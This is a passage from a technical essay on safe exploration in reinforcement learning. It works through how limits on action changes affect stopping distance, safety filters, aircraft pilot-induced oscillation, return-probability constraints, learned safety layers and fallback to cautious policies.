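The growing limit cut the car's rollovers by about a third and hardly affected its final speed. The other parts of RACER, which make the agent judge an action by its worst likely outcomes instead of its average outcome, reduced rollovers more. In a trial with a physical one-tenth-scale car, RACER failed twice during training, both times at low speed, while soft actor-critic failed four times, twice at more than 2 metres per second. These numbers are too small to prove much, but they illustrate that early mistakes do less damage when the agent starts slowly. Stachowicz and Levine note that the method needs some region of actions that is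 safe to begin with, such as driving slowly, but in the solvent tank a small valve setting is not necessarily safe.

Experiments with different amounts of noise show how much the state matters. In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2012) began with a hand-made policy that performed its task safely but not very well. Their algorithm added a little Gaussian noise to the safe policy's actions and returned control to that policy whenever the agent reached an unfamiliar state. In a simulated parking task, the action was a steering command between −1 and 1. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.0009 caused no collisions in 500 trials. When the standard deviation was 0.09, the agent parked better but collided in an average of 78.8 of the 500 trials, or 16 percent.

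An action-change limit of 0.5, a quarter of the steering range, would almost never have affected noise of that size. The collisions happened partly because more noise led the agent to discover shorter routes, which ran closer to the obstacle. When the researchers turned exploration off and tripled the random error in the steering itself, the car collided continually.

Their other tasks included balancing a pole on a cart. Early in training, the familiar states were close to the point where the pole falls, so even slight changes to an action regularly caused a failure. Later, the agent kept the pole closer to vertical. The amount of exploration noise stayed the same, but the failure rate fell from 3.2 percent in the first 4,000 trials to 1.5 percent in the next 8,000. The policy had also improved by then, but the drop fits the earlier algebra, in which the same small change in action can be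 harmless in one state and disastrous in another.

Another difference is that García and Fernández's method keeps each action close to one that a safe policy would take in the current state, whereas an action-change limit keeps it close to the agent's previous action, even if that action was a bad choice.

*SafeExplorer* (2026) similarly varied the noise on HalfCheetah, with ten training runs per setting. The runs averaged 164 falls without added noise, 182 with a standard deviation of 0.05 and 388 with 0.10. They varied so much that even the difference between 164 and 388 could be chance (Welch t-test, p ≈ 0.09). A stress test at 0.20, where the noise was about as large as the recovery policy's corrections, averaged 1,659 falls. Independent noise makes actions both less accurate and more jumpy, so these runs can't show which caused the falls.

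To separate them, an experimenter could keep the overall size of the noise fixed and vary only how much it changes from step to step, with and without a limiter. The failures should be ones that nobody resets, as in the simulated tasks of Shaik and Venkataraman, where a robot can push a block out of its own reach. Such an experiment needs many runs because an irreversible failure ends the run, so each run yields at most one failure. If 20 percent of runs failed without the limit and 10 percent with it, the experimenter would need about 200 runs of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, whereas the studies described here used between five and ten.

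## Can the agent still get back to safety when its actions change slowly?

An action-change limit slows both the agent's approach to danger and its retreat. Whether the agent can still reach safety therefore depends on its previous action as well as on the state, and a tight limit can make an otherwise harmless state unrecoverable.

### A vehicle that has to stop

Suppose a vehicle travels at 10 m/s and can brake at up to 5 m/s². With no limit on how fast its acceleration changes, it stops in 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres. If its acceleration can change by only 2.5 m/s² each second, it needs two seconds to go from coasting to full braking. In that time it travels 16.7 metres and slows to 5 m/s. It then needs another 2.5 metres to stop, for a total of 19.2 metres.

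If the vehicle was accelerating at 5 m/s², its acceleration takes two seconds to fall to zero, and its speed rises to 15 m/s in that time. After two more seconds it is braking fully, but it has only slowed back to 10 m/s and has travelled 53.3 metres. It stops after 63.3 metres in total.

| Acceleration when the driver decides to stop (m/s²) | Stopping distance without the limit (m) | Stopping distance with the limit (m) |
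|---|---|---|
| −5 (already braking fully) | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| −2.5 | 10.0 | 12.2 |
| 0 (coasting) | 10.0 | 19.2 |
| +2.5 | 10.0 | 33.9 |
| +5 | 10.0 | 63.3 |

For a vehicle that coasts at speed v, can brake at b, and may change its acceleration by j each second, the distance is

$$D=\frac{v^2}{2b}+\frac{vb}{2j}-\frac{b^3}{24j^2}$$

provided that it reaches full braking before it stops. The first term is the ordinary braking distance. The second is the distance the vehicle covers at its original speed in half the time it takes to reach full braking, so the limit acts much like a reaction delay, here of one second. The last term is a small correction.

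With a wall 30 metres ahead, the vehicle can stop in time if it was coasting but not if it was accelerating at 2.5 m/s², although its position and speed are the same in both cases. Recoverability is therefore a property of the augmented state, not of the state alone. If f(s, a) is the next state, the designer can find the recoverable pairs by working backwards from safety:

$$R_{k+1}=\big\{(s,a_{\text{prev}}):\ \text{some } a \text{ with } |a-a_{\text{prev}}|\le\delta \text{ does no harm and } (f(s,a),a)\in R_k\big\}$$

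R₀ contains the pairs that are already safe, such as one describing a parked vehicle, and R_k contains those from which the agent can reach safety in k steps. A limit on action changes can shrink these sets but not enlarge them, because it removes some sequences of actions and adds none.

A slower approach doesn't necessarily make up for this. Suppose the vehicle is coasting at 10 m/s, 30 metres from the wall, when an exploring agent starts to accelerate as hard as it can. Without the limit, the agent can wait 0.83 seconds before choosing to brake and still stop in time. With the limit, it can wait only 0.45 seconds, even though the vehicle has gained less than 0.3 m/s by then.

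### Why checking the next action isn't enough

Control engineers often keep a system safe with a control barrier function, a function h of the state that is positive or zero when the state is safe. At each moment, a filter allows only actions that keep h from falling too fast:

$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge-\alpha h$$

The limit on how fast h can fall becomes stricter as h approaches zero. For many machines this condition is linear in the action, and the filter replaces each proposed action with the closest allowed one.

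*Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha, 2026) adds rate limits to a safety filter by centring each actuator's allowed interval on its previous input. It also gives an exact test of whether any allowed action is safe. The test moves every actuator as far as allowed in the direction that helps meet the filter's safety condition, then checks whether the condition holds.

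For example, suppose a fan runs at 60 percent and a coolant pump at 50, each can change by up to 5 points per step, and safety requires the fan's speed plus half the pump's to be at least 92. The controller can reach at most 65 + 27.5 = 92.5 in one step, so a safe action exists. If the policy proposes no change, the algorithm first calculates increases of 5.6 points for the fan and 2.8 for the pump. The fan's increase would exceed its limit, so the algorithm sets the fan to 65 and raises the pump to 54 to meet the safety requirement. With n actuators, this procedure takes at most n passes if the policy's proposal is within the limits.

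If safety required 94, no allowed action would be enough, and the algorithm would report this. With an ordinary solver, the designer may not know whether no safe action exists or the calculation failed, and only the lack of a safe action calls for an emergency response.

Autenrieb and colleagues stress that passing the test now doesn't guarantee passing it later. For example, in the vehicle's case, let h be the distance to the wall minus the ordinary braking distance, v²/10, and let α be 1 per second. At 10 m/s and 25 metres from the wall, h is 15, and the condition allows any acceleration up to 2.5 m/s². If the vehicle is already accelerating at 2.5 m/s², the filter lets it continue. But the table gives its stopping distance as 33.9 metres, so it will hit the wall whatever it does next.

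The function h wrongly assumes that the vehicle can brake fully immediately. The designer can correct h by subtracting the stopping distance under the limit, which depends on the current acceleration. *Integral Control Barrier Functions for Dynamically Defined Control Laws* (2020) provides a framework for such functions, with a safety condition that depends on both the current input and the state.

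### Lag and oscillation

A limiter also makes the executed action lag behind the proposals, by an amount that depends on the size of the proposed swings. Suppose the fan's policy proposes speeds that rise and fall smoothly around 60 percent in a cycle of 16 steps, and the limit δ is 5 points per step. If the proposals swing by 10 points either way, they never change by more than 4 points per step, and the fan follows them exactly. If they swing by 30 points, they change by up to 12 points per step, so the fan's speed zigzags by only about 20 points either way and peaks about two steps after the proposals do.

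For proposals that swing by A either way over N steps, the lag φ satisfies

$$\cos\varphi=\frac{\delta N}{4A}$$

once the action is moving at its limit all the time. A full cycle is 360 degrees, so the fan's lag is 48 degrees.

Like the lag from the filters described earlier, this lag can cause oscillation. If a correction arrives after the error has started to reverse, it pushes the system further the other way. The next correction is then larger and lags even more.

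The best-documented cases come from aircraft, where the limit is how fast the control surfaces can move. On 8 August 1993, a Swedish JAS 39 Gripen fighter crashed during a display over central Stockholm. *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), by Sweden's accident investigation board (SHK), attributes the crash to an imbalance in the control system that let the pilot give commands faster than the control surfaces could carry them out.

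The Gripen is aerodynamically unstable, so a computer keeps it steady with the same surfaces the pilot uses to steer. As the aircraft came out of a slow turn, the pilot briefly pushed the stick fully to the right and then reversed it. The surfaces began to move at their maximum speed, and the delay between the stick and the aircraft's response grew. The pilot's and the computer's corrections together produced larger and larger pitching movements. About 2.5 seconds after leaving the turn, the aircraft was uncontrollable. The pilot ejected unhurt, but about 15 people reported injuries, most of them fairly minor.

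A warning light was meant to come on when the control surfaces had been moving at maximum speed for some time. But the designers had delayed all the aircraft's warnings by about a second to reduce false alarms, and this one came on when the pilot no longer had enough control to respond. The warning therefore failed the warning-time condition from the previous section.

SHK also found that the engineers had known the aircraft could pitch up out of control, but thought the margin was sufficient because they didn't expect a pilot to steer in a way that would cause this. That assumption is even less safe for an exploring agent. In the manufacturer's simulations of landing in turbulence, pilots had to work extremely hard to keep control once the surfaces spent more than about 2 percent of the time at their maximum speed. The same tests showed that pilots moved the stick less in the simulator than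 in real flight, so a limit that seldom takes effect in simulation may take effect more often on the real machine.

*Varieties of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Experience* (National Academies Press) reports that rate limits play a part in a large share of severe oscillations of this kind. It describes a test of a backup control system for the F-14, an American naval fighter, in which the horizontal tail could move at only 10 degrees per second instead of 35. The test team approached a tanker in stages, and the aircraft handled well until it was about 5 feet from the refuelling basket. When its probe touched the basket, the aircraft began to oscillate so violently that it ended up above the tanker's tail, banked at 90 degrees.

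In a later flight with a similar outcome, instruments showed that the pilot's pitch commands tripled in size in the last seconds, as he switched from holding formation to aiming at the basket. By the formula, if the commands move the tail by 3 degrees either way every two seconds, a limit of 10 degrees per second causes no lag. At 9 degrees either way, the lag is 56 degrees of phase, or about a third of a second.

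In the F-14 tests, the team approached the danger gradually but saw no sign of it in the early stages, because the limit had no effect until the pilot needed larger commands. An agent that explores in small steps could likewise miss a danger that appears only when its task suddenly requires quick corrections.

It isn't always clear that rate limits caused the oscillations. Mitchell, Kish and Seo caution in *A flight investigation of pilot-induced oscillation due to rate limiting* that in many of the known events the aircraft seem to have been prone to oscillate before their control surfaces reached the limit. Pilots also differ from learning agents. A policy that receives the previous executed action as an input can learn to allow for the lag, whereas the Gripen's stick gave its pilot no feedback about the surfaces' limits.

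Saab changed the Gripen's software after oscillation had destroyed two of the aircraft. Flight International reported that new filters restricted the pilot's commands when the control surfaces approached their maximum speed and removed the lag when the pilot quickly reversed the stick. SHK had insisted in its report that the stabilizing computer must always have some control in reserve. A designer can apply the same principle to exploration. If the fan may change by 5 points per step, the designer might let exploration use only 2, leaving at least 3 for corrections.

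### Letting the agent retreat faster

One remedy is to exempt an emergency action from the limit. Another is to let the action change faster towards the safe side than away from it. The table shows the vehicle's stopping distance under each rule.

| Rule | From coasting (m) | From accelerating at 5 m/s² (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration may rise or fall by 2.5 m/s² each second | 19.2 | 63.3 |
| It may rise by 2.5 but fall by 10 | 12.4 | 20.8 |
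| Emergency braking is exempt | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Both remedies work only if the limit is in the software. If the brakes themselves take two seconds to reach full force, an exemption from the limit won't make them faster.

The designer must also decide what can trigger the exemption. If the policy can trigger the emergency brake at any time, exploration noise will sometimes trigger it, and the policy may learn to use it for ordinary braking. The vehicle would then jolt as if there were no limit. The designer can avoid this by having a separate monitor trigger the brake, and only when the remaining distance is short.

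A designer can let actions change faster towards safety without adding a monitor, and the formulas of Autenrieb and colleagues already allow different limits in the two directions. But the designer has to know which direction is safe. For a cooling fan it is usually up, for a tank's inlet valve it is down, and for a steering wheel it depends on where the obstacle is.

A sudden stop can itself be dangerous. Suppose a second vehicle follows the first at the same speed, and its driver reacts after one second and then brakes at 5 m/s². To avoid a collision, the second vehicle needs a gap of 10 metres if the first brakes fully at once, but just under a metre if the first brakes gradually under the limit. The exemption that lets the first vehicle stop before the wall can therefore cause a collision behind it.

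Stopping also doesn't help a machine that depends on moving. Moldovan and Abbeel write that novice pilots of model helicopters stay low enough to switch off the engine and still land safely. Switching it off higher up would destroy the helicopter. Pilots of real aircraft can often end an oscillation by letting go of the stick, but National Academies Press points out that this isn't always feasible, for example when the flight path leaves no room for error.

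For the same reason, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, criticize an earlier method, MASE, for relying on an emergency stop that can in effect stop time in any state. A designer who relies on an emergency stop has to check that it works from every state the agent might reach, and with any action the agent might be executing when the stop is triggered.

### Planning with the limit included

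The remaining remedy keeps the limit unchanged and makes the agent act earlier. Before executing a proposed action, the controller simulates that action followed by the fastest retreat the limit allows. If the vehicle would stop short of the wall, the controller executes the action. Otherwise, it takes the first step of the retreat it found last time.

If the agent starts with a retreat that works, it always has one, provided that the model is right and the wall doesn't move. The agent can use the retreat that the controller has just simulated if the proposal was accepted, or the rest of the old retreat if it was rejected. This holds for any δ. It also holds when stopping is unsafe, since the retreat can be any sequence of actions that ends somewhere safe.

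An agent that must always be able to get back to safety can't explore as much. A vehicle that must always be able to stop within the limit on action changes can't coast at 10 m/s within 19 metres of a wall, whereas a vehicle without the limit could get as close as 10 metres. The harder problem is that an agent usually has to explore because it lacks a reliable model, so it may not be able to tell whether it can still stop.

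### A required probability of return

Moldovan and Abbeel proposed in 2012 that an agent should explore only in ways that leave it likely to be able to return to its starting state. Suppose someone recalls the agent at a random moment. An exploration policy is acceptable if some return policy would then bring the agent back with probability at least p, which the designer chooses.

The agent doesn't know the environment exactly, so it assigns probabilities to the possible versions. The same return policy has to work well enough across them, so it isn't enough for each version to have some way back. If the way back is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the wrong choice is irreversible, an agent that leaves has only an even chance of getting back.

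Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether an acceptable policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. Their algorithm therefore uses a cautious estimate that never overstates the chance of return. It first finds the best return policy and estimates the probability of returning from each state. It then looks for the exploration policy that should teach the agent the most while keeping the average return probability at the moment of recall above p. The algorithm repeats the whole calculation after every step because each step reveals more of the map.

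In one of their grid worlds, moving east carried a 20 percent risk that the agent could not return, because one of five possible heights of an unseen square would block its path. With p = 1, the agent stayed away even though there was far more to discover in the east, but it went when p was low enough. In this case, the agent acted on a cautious estimate that put the risk at 40 percent, double its actual value.

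The constraint also helped the agent explore more. In randomly generated grid worlds, constrained agents uncovered a larger share of the map than unconstrained ones, which tended to get stuck early. The constraint had the same effect in a simulation of a rover on a 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. The table shows how much the entropy of its map fell over 15,000 steps, a measure of how much it learned.

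| Required probability of return | Reduction in entropy | Planning time per step (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,214 | 1.6 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater. A simpler constraint that used only the average of the possible maps did no better, even with p = 0.98. With p = 1, the rover could not explore safely at all. A designer who wants to rule out irreversible harm completely may therefore have to give up exploration.

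To include an action-change limit, the designer would add the previous action to the state and make both policies obey the limit, so that the return starts from whatever the agent was doing when it was recalled. "Home" would also need a narrower definition, since a rover that passes its base at full speed hasn't returned safely. If the rover had 11 speeds, the 5,000 squares of the Mars map would become 55,000 combinations of square and speed, and the algorithm would have to plan over all of them at every step. Even without a limit, safety methods of this kind are hard to scale up to complex tasks, according to Wendl and colleagues.

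### Learning what is reversible, and asking for help

If the agent can't calculate its chance of returning to safety, it can try to learn it. For example, it can stop exploring at various points, try to get back, and record whether it succeeds. A network trained on these records predicts the chance of return from a new state, and the controller blocks actions whose predicted chance is too low.

The network learns most about irreversible states by entering them, which on a real machine causes a permanent loss each time. Simulations or old logs can supply some examples. Even if the agent has returned to safety in all of 100 independent attempts from similar states, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

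When action changes are limited, the network needs the previous executed action as an input, and the agent must make its recorded return attempts under the same limit. Otherwise a vehicle coasting at 10 m/s, 15 metres from a wall, would be recorded as able to stop in time, when under the limit it can't.

An agent that isn't sure it can return may ask a person for help before it acts. It then has to know when to ask, how long an answer will take, and what it can safely do in the meantime. A parked rover can safely wait. Moldovan and Abbeel give the communication delay with Mars as 16.6 minutes, in which a rover at top speed would cover about 20 metres, so a moving rover should stop before it asks.

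Under an action-change limit, the agent has to ask earlier. If the vehicle coasts at 10 m/s while it waits two seconds for an answer, it travels 20 metres and may then need another 19.2 to stop, so it must ask at least 39.2 metres from the wall. Without the limit, 30 metres would be enough. It can ask closer to the wall if it starts braking as soon as it asks, but then it will also slow down many times when the answer is "go ahead".

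### A learned safety layer

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, addressed machines whose safety depends on a measurable quantity, such as a temperature or the distance to a wall. Their method learns how the next action will change that quantity:

$$c(s')\approx c(s)+g(s)^\top a$$

Here c is the safety signal, which must stay below a cap C, and g(s) is the output of a small neural network that predicts how strongly each dimension of the action affects the signal. The network learns from records of single steps, which can come from any policy.

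A safety layer then changes the policy's proposal u as little as possible so that the predicted signal stays below the cap. If only one constraint matters at a time, the answer takes one line:

$$a=u-\lambda\,g(s),\qquad \lambda=\max\left(0,\ \frac{g(s)^\top u+c(s)-C}{g(s)^\top g(s)}\right)$$

Suppose a ball is at position 0.85, a wall is at 1, and the designer sets the cap C at 0.9 to leave some room. The action is the ball's velocity, and each step moves the ball by a tenth of it, so g is 0.1. If the policy proposes a velocity of 1, the predicted position is 0.95, which is above the cap. The layer reduces the velocity to 0.5, and the ball ends the step at 0.9.

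Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on two tasks with a ball and two with a spaceship, using ten training runs per task. They first trained the network on 1,000 episodes of random actions for each task. With the layer, they counted no violations in any run. Penalizing the agent for approaching the walls still led to violations at all six safety margins they tried. The layer also sped up learning, and in the spaceship tasks the agent learned to reach the target only with the layer.

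The count excludes the random episodes used to train the network, which ended whenever the agent hit a wall. On a real machine, the designer would need existing logs or a cautious backup controller to get this data safely.

The layer also predicts only one step ahead. Dalal and colleagues restrict their claim to systems whose actions have relatively short-term consequences, and they allow for inertia by setting the cap some distance from the wall. As written, their model predicts that the signal won't change if the action is zero, which is wrong for a spaceship drifting towards a wall with its engines off.

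A limit on action changes makes each action affect the agent for longer. If the ball's previous velocity was 1 and the velocity may change by only 0.3 per step, the layer can reduce it to 0.7 but not to 0.5. The ball passes the cap and reaches 0.97 before turning back, so the spare room is just enough. With a limit of 0.1, the ball hits the wall on the second step. The designer would have to choose the cap based on how long the ball takes to reverse from its greatest possible velocity.

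The one-line formula also no longer applies under the limit, because the safety constraint and the limits on several dimensions of the action can all restrict the action at once. The algorithm of Autenrieb and colleagues solves this problem when there is one safety constraint. It can also report that no allowed action satisfies the constraint, but the designer still has to decide what the agent should do then.

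### Falling back on a cautious policy

A common answer is to hand control to a policy that is safe but performs modestly. Dalal and colleagues describe this as standard practice in industrial systems, where a conservative controller takes over when the main one approaches a limit. SOOPER, a 2026 method by Wendl and colleagues, makes the handover part of learning.

SOOPER starts with a cautious policy trained in a simulator or on existing data. During each episode, it adds up the safety costs so far, such as penalties for hitting obstacles. Before the agent executes a proposed action, SOOPER estimates the further cost of taking that action and then following the cautious policy. If this estimate plus the costs so far is below the budget, the agent executes the proposal. Otherwise, the cautious policy chooses the action. Ignoring discounting, if the budget is 10 and the costs so far are 6,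 SOOPER would accept a proposal with an estimated further cost of 3 and reject one with 4.5.

The estimate is deliberately pessimistic. SOOPER trains several neural networks to predict what the environment will do and adds a penalty to the cost where their predictions differ. As the agent gathers data, the predictions differ less and the cautious policy takes over less often.

The agent does most of its learning inside these predictions, where mistakes are harmless. A simulated episode ends as soon as the cautious policy would take over, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward that the cautious policy would then earn, so it learns to avoid a handover when it can safely do better on its own. It also earns a bonus for visiting situations where the networks disagree, which encourages it to gather useful data on the real machine.

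Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those the cautious policy had trained on. Over five training runs per task, SOOPER was the only one of four methods to stay within the safety budget in every task. They also trained a small remote-controlled race car, which chose actions 60 times a second, to reach a goal behind three tyres. In five runs on the real car, the average cost stayed within the budget throughout, and the final policy earned about twice the reward of the cautious one.

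Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SOOPER stays within its budget in every episode. The proof assumes that the agent has a cautious policy that is safe under every plausible model, and that there are limits on how abruptly the environment can respond. But the budget applies to the expected cost, so if a crash costs 1 and the budget is 0.1, a policy that crashes in one episode in ten is acceptable, ignoring discounting. The method also assumes that the agent starts afresh after each episode, which an irreversible failure would prevent. The researchers list two open problems, which are enforcing limits on particular states with high probability and learning without resets.

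An action-change limit matters most at the handover from the learned policy to the cautious one. The learned policy may be accelerating when the cautious policy outputs full braking, and the limiter would then delay the brakes. If the cost estimates assume immediate braking, SOOPER will hand over too late. To make the handover come earlier, the designer can include the previous executed action in the estimates and train the cautious policy with the limiter in place. The designer can also exempt the cautious policy from the limit if the machine and its surroundings can withstand the jolt.
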